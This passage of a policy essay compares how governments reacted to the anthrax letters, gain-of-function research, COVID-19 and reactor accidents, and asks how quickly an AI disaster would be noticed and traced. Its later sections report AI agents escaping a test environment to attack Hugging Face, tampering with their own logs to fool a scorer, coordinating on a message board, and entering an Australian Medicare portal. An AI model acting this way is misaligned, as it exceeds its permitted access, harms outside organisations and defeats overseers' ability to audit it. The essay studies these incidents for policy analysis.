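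The controls covered more laboratories than scientists had expected. In late 2002 some safety experts thought 200 to 250 would have to comply, but the government counted 1,653 that held listed agents, according to The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents*.

At the same time, the government paid for much more of this research. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which funds most civilian work on pathogens, spent about $200 million on biodefence in 2001 and an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004. Some of the money later supported gain-of-function experiments on flu viruses. The number of laboratories at the highest level of containment, which handle untreatable diseases such as Ebola, rose from five before the attacks to 15 by 2007, counting at least one still in planning. By 2008 the CDC had registered 1,362 laboratories at the next level down, according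 to The Scientist.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that no single agency had planned this expansion. Several had each built the laboratories they thought they needed, and none knew how many the country had or what risk they posed together. Accidents usually came from human error or poor management, and new laboratories had less experience. One university had failed to report that its staff had been exposed to listed pathogens.

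In August 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's institute for research on infectious diseases, had sent the letters alone. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academies later said that the scientific evidence by itself was not enough to determine where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had legitimate access to the pathogen, and the government responded to the attack by giving more people such access. By the end of 2012 more than 13,000 people had approval to handle listed pathogens.

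The government only later wrote rules aimed at insiders. A 2010 order required officials to identify the most dangerous pathogens, and laboratories that hold them must now assess staff before and after giving them access. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) notes that, for manufactured genetic material, the programme covers complete virus genomes but still does not cover shorter dangerous sequences.

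### Did the controls slow the research?

Many scientists feared that the rules would drive people out of the field. Dias and colleagues (2010) tested this by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover. The first two columns of figures below come from Morse, who reviews their study, and the last two are calculated from the first two.

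| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper | Increase relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

Research on the listed organisms became much more expensive, even allowing for the general rise in costs. The rules explain some of the increase. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of researchers in the field said they had used research money for security upgrades. But Morse points out that the study did not account for the type of research, and experiments on infected animals in high-containment laboratories cost far more than ordinary bench work. The sudden large increase in funding may also have lowered the number of papers per dollar, because new laboratories and teams take years to produce results.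 Morse helped write the original rules, so he has some reason to defend them, but these objections are sound.

The fears about collaboration mostly did not come true. The number of papers rose, more institutions took part, and no small group of laboratories came to control access to the field. New scientists entered, though many did not stay. Collaboration with foreign colleagues increased on Ebola but declined on anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. Researchers told Dias and colleagues that transferring samples, especially abroad, had become slow and tedious.

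It is much harder to say whether the rules made anyone safer. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. Only one listed agent went missing, during one of 3,412 transfers. But we have no comparable count from before the rules, and many of the listed organisms live in soil or animals, where a trained person could collect them.

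### Who lost access and who gained it

The American response to the attacks suggests that after a disaster caused by an enemy, a government restricts private access to a technology while using more of it itself. Pathogen research comes closest to this pattern but fits it only in part. Harris could not legally obtain plague today, and the government funds much more work on such diseases. But universities received many of the new laboratories, so more people had access than before, although the government decided who they were.

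The NSA's surveillance powers expanded enormously, but nobody stopped private companies from collecting personal data. The government relied on the data these companies held, and stricter privacy rules would have left it with less data to request. In aviation, passengers lost some freedom. The state took over the screening but not the airlines, and became a much larger employer. In 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed the TSA. The department brought together 180,000 staff from 22 federal organisations, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, a comparison of American and South Korean institutions.

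The difference seems to depend on what the government can do with the technology. Officials had little use for more airliners, but phone records and anthrax research both seemed to offer protection against another attack. AI might too, if an enemy had used it. Governments don't have that motive after a reactor accident, because building more reactors doesn't protect against another accident.

The same government acted in all three fields during the same months of fear, so they are not independent tests. Germany offers a partial check, because it had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but no deaths, and it passed no new law on pathogen security. Morse, drawing on the security scholar Jonathan Tucker, explains that German officials treated bioterrorism mainly as a public-health problem. They also had less to add, because since 1900 German law had required scientists to have a licence to work with dangerous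 pathogens.

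## Why was gain-of-function research paused without a disaster, and what did COVID-19 change?

Some of the US government's biodefence spending after 2001 paid for flu research. In 2011 two US-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu in much the same way as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely passed from one person to another. Nobody fell ill because of the experiments.

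The argument over gain-of-function research helped persuade the US government to stop funding it from 2014 to 2017. COVID-19 later killed millions of people, and many Americans came to believe that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Yet the government, which had acted faster after a few laboratory mistakes that infected nobody, did not order another general pause until May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

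### The researchers' own pause

Most gain-of-function experiments are uncontroversial. For example, mice do not normally catch the MERS virus, which can kill people, so researchers developed a strain that infects mice to study the disease, according to Evans and Muldoon (2021). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he and other critics object to a small category of work that could make a dangerous pathogen better at causing a pandemic.

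Supporters of the ferret experiments said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics thought this benefit was small, and feared that the altered virus could escape or somebody could copy the work. In December 2011 a board that advises the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of the methods. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both journals published them that year.

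In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop this work for 60 days, and they kept to the pause for a year. In 1974, biologists had similarly put off some of the first experiments that combined DNA from different species. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then wrote safety guidelines for that field. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a replacement for those guidelines that would cover all biohazards.

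The flu researchers' pause probably held because few laboratories could do the work, and the others would have noticed a new paper from any of them. But the researchers also decided when to end it. In January 2013 they announced that governments had been given enough time to consider the matter, and those in countries with rules in place went back to work. Evans and Muldoon point out that the American rules of the time covered only flu.

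### Why the government stepped in

In June 2014 the CDC disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because colleagues had not killed the bacteria properly. Weeks later a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The CDC then admitted that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. The Verge's *White house halts research into super strains of infectious diseases* (2014) reported that the researcher responsible had been rushing to a meeting.

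These mishaps showed that some of the country's best-equipped laboratories made elementary mistakes. Although none involved a gain-of-function experiment, they strengthened the case of scientists who already wanted the ferret work to stop. That July, Lipsitch and others publicly called for a halt until someone had properly weighed the risks.

The White House announced a pause in October 2014. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021), it applied to federal funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. The White House mentioned biosafety "incidents" at federal research centres without naming them, and The Verge could not establish which ones it meant. Evans and Muldoon link that year's scares to the widening of American policy beyond flu.

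The government refused new grants for this work and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. About 20 projects stopped at first, but NIH later exempted about half of them, mostly work on flu surveillance and on animals for testing MERS treatments. The pause did not cover private companies, laboratories funded by other governments, or research on other pathogens.

Kingdon's three streams (problem, policy and politics) fit this case well. The mishaps were a problem anyone could understand, and critics had been working out remedies since 2011. The politics were easy because the government was the main funder and could act without a new law, and only a few research groups lost anything. Because the pause disrupted so little, it required a much smaller shock than closing a country's reactors would have.

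The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began requiring the Department of Health and Human Services to weigh risks and benefits before NIH could fund work likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. By early 2023 the department had reviewed only three projects. NIH staff decided which proposals to send it, and the definition of covered research left out much work done for surveillance or vaccines. NIH had also decided that neither the pause nor the later review applied to coronavirus experiments it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American non-profit.

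The pause therefore delayed a handful of projects for up to three years and left behind a review that seldom happened.

### A pandemic with a disputed cause

The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan in late 2019. A rumour soon spread that the virus had come from a laboratory there, and expert institutions and large news organisations rejected it as a baseless and even racist conspiracy theory, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. President Trump promoted the idea while blaming China for the pandemic, and many people's views on the virus's origin became tied to their views of Trump.

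American intelligence agencies disagreed too. In 2021 the FBI leaned towards a laboratory accident, while several other agencies leaned towards infection from animals. The Department of Energy and later the CIA came to favour a laboratory accident, both with low confidence. China did not share all its data on the earliest cases. In polls from 2023, about two-thirds of Americans thought the virus had come from a Chinese laboratory, with more than four-fifths of Republicans and about half of Democrats holding that view.

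The Option Space contrasts this with Chernobyl, where the fallout pointed to a Soviet reactor. It argues that the dispute over COVID-19's origin and the rivalry between the United States and China obstructed the kind of quick technical cooperation that followed Chernobyl. Governments did agree on a pandemic treaty in 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. The treaty deals mainly with preparedness and with sharing vaccines and information about pathogens. It has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States is not taking part.

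Even proof that COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident would not have settled the argument about gain-of-function research. A scientist could have caught an unaltered virus while collecting samples from bats, in which case the remedy would be safer fieldwork and better laboratories. Blaming the disputed experiments requires showing both that the virus came from a laboratory and that someone there had altered it, whereas linking Three Mile Island to nuclear power required no such evidence.

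Caution was arguably justified even without certainty about the pandemic's origin. If there was a one-in-ten chance that an experiment had caused a pandemic with about seven million reported deaths, the expected toll was 700,000. But politicians rarely restrict people for something they probably did not do. The accusation also made virologists defensive. In January 2023 more than 150 experts published a commentary on the renewed scrutiny of virus research, reported in Medical Xpress' *Virologists call for rational discourse on gain of function research* (2023).

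### From review to prohibition

Congress took one limited step in December 2022, when it barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries of concern, such as China. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy that merged several earlier sets of rules. It sorted risky research into two categories, the second covering work that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. Scientists had to judge whether their own projects fell into either category, and a committee at their institution would then check.

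That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and required a replacement policy within 120 days. He implied that such work might have caused the pandemic, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy. In June it told scientists that it would accept no requests for exemptions, whereas during the earlier pause it had exempted about half the projects.

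The White House missed its September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until August, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared in July 2026.

The new policy prohibits federal funding for research that aims to produce any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The rule covers anything from a flu virus to a crop disease. If it is unclear whether the ban covers a project, an agency can fund it only after a single independent board decides that it does not. The main weakness of the 2017 review was that it left this decision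 to the agencies that give out the grants. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

| | Pause of 2014–2017 | Rules since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens covered | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any biological agent |
| Projects stopped | About 20 | 40 in 2025, and at least several more since |
| Exemptions | About half | None accepted in 2025 |
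| Intended replacement | Case-by-case review | Funding ban, with a board for unclear cases |
| Private research | Untouched | Still legal, but institutions with federal life-science money must report it |

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its director, Jay Bhattacharya, calls the policy the first explicit prohibition. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and thinks it would have ruled out the ferret experiments. He also notes that most of its seven categories come from a 2004 National Academies report. That report followed the anthrax letters, so officials had known of most of the categories for about twenty years, and COVID-19 mainly gave a later president a reason to use them.

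Other scientists think the wording is too loose. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon that the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government means to discourage all research on infectious disease. The suspensions give her view some support, since about half of the 40 projects that NIH stopped concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's report. Other suspended projects dealt with antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly.

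The government can enforce the policy only through its own spending. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would need a new law. The government only encourages companies that take no federal money to follow the same procedures. Abroad, it can withhold grants and urge others to stop.

Much of the new system was also unfinished in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires the suspended projects to wait until the review board exists and the agencies have issued their guidance. Counting from the date on the policy, the board was due on 18 October and the guidance on 17 November. On 17 November the law firm Jones Day (2026) described the July policy and the need for a new law, but mentioned no guidance. The 2025 suspensions apparently remained the main restriction in practice.

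### Soares's argument from a failed test

Nate Soares drew a gloomy conclusion from the years after the pandemic in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, which he posted as So8res in October 2022. At the time, he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe.

Early in 2021 he had urged people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to push governments for sensible policy on dangerous pathogens. He saw it as a practice run for AI. Gain-of-function research should have been easy to restrict, since the public often paid for it and hardly anyone profited from it. Companies stand to make enormous sums from AI, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from it is harder to follow. He reasoned that if governments would not ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic had killed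 millions, they would not manage to restrict AI after an AI disaster.

By his account, the practice run achieved "approximately nothing". The government went on funding dangerous experiments and did not spend seriously on measures that might help. Soares had some sympathy for the hope that sensible advisers would hold more senior posts by the next crisis, but asked why anyone should expect them to be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

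Another participant noted that about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was dropped from President Biden's main spending bill. But a British reader had found it quite easy to influence policy during the same pandemic, and wondered why their experiences differed so much. Soares was judging governments in general largely by what the US government did.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, and he thought there was still perhaps a 10 percent chance of sensible action on AI. COVID-19 was one example of how governments respond. Others suggested the response to 11 September, the repair of computers before the year 2000, and the American programme that helped former Soviet states secure their nuclear weapons. A defender of Soares answered that AI would be harder than any of these, so governments would have to do better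 than they ever had.

Participants also disagreed about which technologies are hard to ban. One recalled a researcher's conclusion that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", as with chemical weapons of little use on a modern battlefield. That supports Soares, because many people want AI. Another pointed out that nuclear weapons spread slowly even though many governments wanted them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and could pressure their allies.

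The forecaster Eli Lifland tried to put a number on the question. He estimated the chance that at least one AI warning shot would happen, that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, that they would have the influence to get it adopted, and that the plan would then make the difference between catastrophe and a good future:

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.66 percent

Most of the pessimism in Lifland's result comes from the last figure, which is about how hard it is to make AI safe, so he agrees with Soares less than it appears. Without that figure, the product is about 13 percent. He was much more hopeful that a warning shot would lead governments or companies to adopt a good plan than his overall answer suggests. He acknowledged that all four figures were quick guesses.

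The AI researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah expected a warning shot to matter mostly by influencing AI companies, more than governments, for example by persuading the companies to put more people on safety. The flu researchers' pause of 2012 is some evidence for this, since 39 scientists stopped work for a year under public pressure, without being ordered to. But they gave up far less than a company with investors and rivals would by stopping.

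### The nuclear reply

The blog post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* gives a different answer. It replies to the writer David Chapman, who had argued, much as Soares did, that people would shrug off an AI catastrophe as they had the pandemic.

One writer argues that a pandemic is the wrong comparison for an AI disaster because people regard diseases as natural. When people die of one, the public sees dull institutional failures and nobody obvious to punish. Three Mile Island caused no confirmed deaths, but it gave opponents of nuclear power a company and an industry to blame, and he argues that they used it to make new reactors prohibitively expensive. If journalists could blame millions of deaths on a famous technology company, he expects that politicians would race to condemn it and AI research would nearly shut down. He thinks American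 gain-of-function laboratories escaped this kind of reaction because COVID-19 did not come from them.

The best part of this reply is its distinction between natural and man-made harm. It explains both the 2014 pause, when particular laboratories had undeniably made the mistakes, and the long delay after 2020. But the nuclear evidence is weaker than the post assumes, because American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident. When questioned, the post's author accepted that several other differences also mattered. One commenter noted that a country can prevent meltdowns on its own territory without help, while preventing pandemics requires cooperation. The commenter also thought a limit on private business was easier to pass than a bill that spends public money, since voters notice the spending more than the lost growth.

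Both arguments try to explain why the United States had not acted on gain-of-function research, but in 2025 the government ordered a restriction. In 2022 a reader had asked Soares whether his estimate would change if the government restricted the research within a year. The order came two and a half years after that question. It weakens his claim that a pandemic could not produce a restriction, but it does not refute his larger point, because he was asking for a worldwide ban or equally good coordination.

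Soares's inference holds only if governments saw COVID-19 as a warning about this research and ignored it. For the first few years that was hardly true, because many officials believed the virus had come from animals and so had no particular reason to restrict laboratories. His assumption that AI is harder to restrict is much better supported. The pause on gain-of-function research met little resistance, since it suspended only a few dozen grants, yet the federal government still took years to act and lacks the power to stop private work.

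The nuclear reply depends on people quickly agreeing about who was responsible, but American agencies still disagree about where COVID-19 came from six years later. One commenter imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with some experts blaming an AI, others blaming human hackers or thieves, and the public losing interest before anyone could prove the case. The reply also depends on the disaster being large. Another commenter expected big AI disasters to bring strong rules but thought small ones, from weaker systems, were more likely to come first.

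The respondent did not expect the crackdown to be wise. He predicted something like the response to 11 September, with a new security bureaucracy and "a war in the wrong country". One commenter worried that Congress would write AI rules in terms it understood and accidentally outlaw some of the most promising safety work. NIH has already suspended studies of antibodies and of a treatable disease in the name of preventing the next pandemic.

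## Would an AI disaster be as visible and as traceable as these were?

Americans knew which company owned the damaged reactor within hours of the accident at Three Mile Island, but nearly seven years after COVID-19 appeared, they still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory. Governments can hardly restrict a technology for causing harm until they learn of the harm and settle on its source, so predicting the reaction to an AI disaster requires estimating how long both would take.

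### From the harm to an agreed source

Both delays in the table are measured from the start of the harm. The source counts as agreed once the people who must act accept which technology and which organisation caused the harm, even if nobody yet knows exactly what went wrong.

| Event | Start of the harm | Until the public knew | Until people agreed on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 1957 | About 4 years | About 4 years |
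| Three Mile Island | 28 March 1979 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Chernobyl | 26 April 1986 | Under 3 days | Under 3 days |
| 11 September hijackings | 11 September 2001 | Minutes | 3 days |
| Anthrax letters | 18 September 2001 | About 2 weeks | Nearly 7 years, with some doubt remaining |
| Fukushima | 11 March 2011 | Hours | Hours |
| Gain-of-function experiments | No outbreak | – | – |
| COVID-19 | Late 2019 | Weeks | Still disputed |
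| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 5 days | 10 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 14 weeks | 14 weeks |

The locations and owners of the reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima were known from the start. The Kemeny Commission took seven months to fully explain the first accident, and the Japanese parliament's commission took 16 months to explain the second, but politicians did not wait for these explanations. Four days after the tsunami, Merkel's government ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down.

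Chernobyl also happened at an identifiable site, but the Soviet government controlled the news from it, as it had for decades after the Kyshtym explosion. In 1986, though, Swedish detectors picked up the fallout.

The thalidomide disaster had no site, because women took the drug at home, so doctors had little to go on except the unusual injuries. Anthrax is rare enough for doctors to notice a single case, but the FBI still had to find out who had posted the letters. Scientists identified the COVID-19 virus within weeks, but that did not settle how the first person caught it.

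### Two incidents with OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on cybersecurity problems when the agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. The company concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole operation, but it did not know which model the agents used. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the attack on 20 July, still without identifying who was responsible.

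OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It disclosed this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

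As with Chernobyl, an outsider noticed first, using instruments that the responsible organisation did not control. The Swedes could use the weather to work out where the fallout had come from, but Hugging Face needed OpenAI to come forward. The earliest signs were also visible only inside OpenAI, which missed several of them in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

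The Medicare incident took much longer to become public. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public files as well as public ones. Officials have found no evidence that it reached patients' records.

The Australian Computer Society's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Prime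 Minister Anthony Albanese spoke about it publicly on 23 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

The 14 weeks divide roughly as follows:

8 weeks when nobody knew + 4 weeks when only OpenAI knew + 2 weeks when only OpenAI and Australian officials could have known ≈ 14 weeks

OpenAI may have found the incident some time before 12 August, which would shorten the first period and lengthen the second. In the last two weeks, officials also wanted some control over the timing. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

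Hugging Face found its intruder because it was watching for one. Services Australia searched its logs for traces of the agent only after OpenAI emailed it, almost three months after the event. Outside instruments help only if somebody checks them or, as at Forsmark, they sound an alarm.

In a third case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees had known for weeks. The table can include only disclosed incidents. Developers may have overlooked others in their records or kept them private, so the typical delay for AI could be longer than these examples suggest.

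### Logs and physical evidence

In some ways the July attack left better evidence than any of the earlier disasters. Nobody could look inside the Three Mile Island reactor until 1982, and engineers needed several more years to establish how much of the core had melted. Investigators trying to understand the operators' mistakes had to ask them afterwards what they had been thinking. Lenz, the Hamburg doctor who linked thalidomide to birth defects, depended on mothers remembering a sedative they had taken months earlier.

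METR and Redwood, by contrast, could read what the agents had done and much of the reasoning they had written down as they worked. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Forlini reports their finding that around 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. METR and Redwood published this about six weeks after the attack. Logs can also be read long after an event, so OpenAI could discover the Medicare incident in eight-week-old records.

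The company under investigation usually holds the logs, which weakens them as evidence. Fallout from Chernobyl landed where anyone with a detector could measure it, beyond the Soviet government's control. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate, gave them the transcripts and limited their work to 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI hid evidence, but outsiders would have had trouble telling if it had.

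METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents had also made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to treat some of those actions as cheating. A damaged reactor can mislead investigators, as the water gauge at Three Mile Island misled the operators, but it doesn't deliberately alter its records. Future agents might do this more skilfully, and investigators would then need copies of the logs that the agents could not reach.

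The three outside investigators also had far too much to read. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and the transcripts alone contained as much text as 10,000 novels (Albergotti 2026, *Humans can't fight AI with AI*). They used AI models to do most of the reading, with $400,000 of credit from OpenAI. Some of these models adopted the attackers' point of view and described their conduct too kindly. One model suggested that another had overstated its concern about an agent's use of stolen credentials, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which referred to the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

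The commercial models Hugging Face first tried refused to analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use a freely downloadable model on its own computers instead.

Records held by two separate parties would solve part of the problem. Hugging Face had its own log of the attack, so anyone with access to both sets of records could look for actions that appeared in only one. An attack on an outside organisation is therefore easier to verify than harm that happens entirely within a developer's own systems, where there may be no second record.

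### Alarm without deaths

An AI incident could frighten people without killing anyone. The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, yet it took up 40 percent of the television networks' evening news in its first week, and 36 percent of respondents in a New York Times poll thought it could end in a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor cannot produce. A 1961 accident at an army reactor in Idaho killed its three operators but drew far less public attention.

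One reason for the difference is that the Idaho accident ended almost at once, while the Pennsylvania accident went unresolved for days as officials contradicted one another. Polls from earlier in the 1970s had already shown distrust of the nuclear industry, so its reassurances did little good.

AI companies have begun to run into similar trouble. Australian officials had rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact, but Albanese called it unacceptable and mostly criticized OpenAI for taking "way too long" to tell the government. OpenAI also had its early explanation of the July attack disputed. On 21 July it said that its models had gone to extreme lengths to obtain the answers to a test, but METR and Redwood later concluded that the agents could already produce answers and mainly wanted to fool the scorer into accepting them. OpenAI's account made the agents' motives sound more benign. If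 a company has to correct a reassuring account after a worse accident, people may distrust everything it says next.

However, people near Harrisburg feared for their own and their children's physical safety. The July attack, in which an agent opened files on a statistics portal, worried officials and security specialists, but it gave the public little to picture and no danger to escape. An AI incident without deaths would probably need to threaten people physically, at least for a few days, to cause alarm on the scale of Three Mile Island.

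### A blackout caused by an agent

Hinton's AI Chernobyl, a vast brownout caused by an AI attack, would meet that condition. Everyone affected would know within minutes that something had gone wrong, but finding out who or what caused it would take longer.

In August 2003 a power failure cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. On the first day Canadian officials blamed lightning at a power plant in New York, which the Americans denied. A joint task force took three months to publish an interim report. It found that an Ohio utility had let trees grow too close to its power lines, and that the utility's operators had not noticed that their alarm software had failed or understood how bad the situation was.

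In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say they think AI researchers should study this kind of accident. They argue that disasters in complex systems often have no single root cause and can happen even when every component works as designed. If an agent helped cause a blackout, the electricity company could blame the model, the developer could blame the company for giving the model too much control or protecting its own network badly, and both might be right.

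AI could be blamed for a disaster even if it was only one of several causes. Three Mile Island had human causes as well as a stuck valve, but the public still became more hostile to reactors. Mixed causes probably matter more in court, where someone has to divide the damages, than in news coverage.

How quickly people agreed on the source would depend on whose agent it was. If the electricity company had installed it, the supplier's name would be in a contract, and reporters might learn it the same day. If the agent had broken in from outside, the company, like Hugging Face, might know within days that an AI was responsible without knowing whose it was.

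The July attack was a favourable case for tracing the cause, because a large developer was running the agents, found their activity in its own records and admitted it. A criminal running a downloaded model on rented computers would not come forward, and neither would a hostile state. Governments might also suspect an enemy before considering an accident. If they blamed the wrong country, a mistake by a developer's agents could become an international crisis before anyone had examined the logs.

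### A pathogen designed with AI help

Doctors would probably notice an outbreak of an artificial disease within weeks, as they did with COVID-19. The pathogen's genetic sequence might contain signs of engineering, though the argument over COVID-19 suggests that experts could dispute them for years. The sequence could not show whether the designer had consulted an AI model, a textbook or a colleague. Evidence that a model had helped would be in records of the designer's conversations with it, stored on the AI developer's computers or, if the model was downloadable, perhaps only on the designer's own.

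Investigators would therefore have to find the person before they could identify the AI. In the anthrax letters case, the FBI took nearly seven years to find its suspect, who died before a court could test the evidence. Even if investigators had the person's conversations with the model, they would have to show that its help had mattered. The developer would argue that a trained biologist might have succeeded without it.

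The delay could also be short. The FBI named the 11 September hijackers within three days, partly because they had travelled under their own names. If police arrested a living suspect soon after an outbreak, they could demand his AI account records, and the model's role might become public within a week. A developer might recognise the conversations and report them first. Such a case would be more dramatic than any reactor accident, because people could read what the model had written.

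If nobody found the culprit, the public would have no reason to connect the outbreak with AI. People would more likely blame a laboratory or a foreign government, as many did after 2020, and any restrictions would fall on biologists.

### Slow harm spread over many users

The hardest harm to see would be a small increase in risk across many users. Suppose patients who relied on a model's medical advice had a 10.5 percent chance of some common complication, compared with 10 percent for everyone else. Among 100 million such patients, the model would cause 500,000 extra complications, but no doctor would notice anything unusual.

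A rule of thumb from medical statistics shows how much harder this is to detect than thalidomide was. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. For thalidomide, McBride's rates of malformation were about 20 percent and 1.5 percent:

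16 × 0.1075 × 0.8925 ÷ 0.185² ≈ 45

For the imaginary medical model, the figure is far larger:

16 × 0.1025 × 0.8975 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 59,000

One hospital could collect 45 pregnancies, but finding 59,000 users of the model and 59,000 similar non-users would take a national study. That might be impossible if nearly everyone used the same few models.

Even severe injuries can go unnoticed if they are scattered. The Therac-25, a radiation machine with faulty software, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, but each hospital saw only one or two. Kroll and colleagues write that operators and regulators discounted the incidents because they trusted the machine's design too much.

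They also describe a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for additional care. It used spending on a patient's treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how much care they needed. The developers had worried about bias but still missed this problem.

AI developers are better placed to find such harm than drug companies were in the 1950s. Grünenthal did not know who was taking its pills, whereas a company that runs a chatbot can record every conversation. It could search millions of conversations for dangerous advice, or compare users who received different versions of a model. But the company seldom learns what happened to the users afterwards, and their doctors seldom know what the model told them. Researchers discovered the bias in the hospital model in 2019 because they could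 compare the scores it had given patients with their medical records.

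## Would AI companies and governments respond as those in the earlier cases did?

The US government can act quickly against an AI company, even when nobody is known to have been harmed. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, it ordered Anthropic to cut off the model's foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later, the White House responded with a voluntary agreement that took 11 weeks to reach.

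### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

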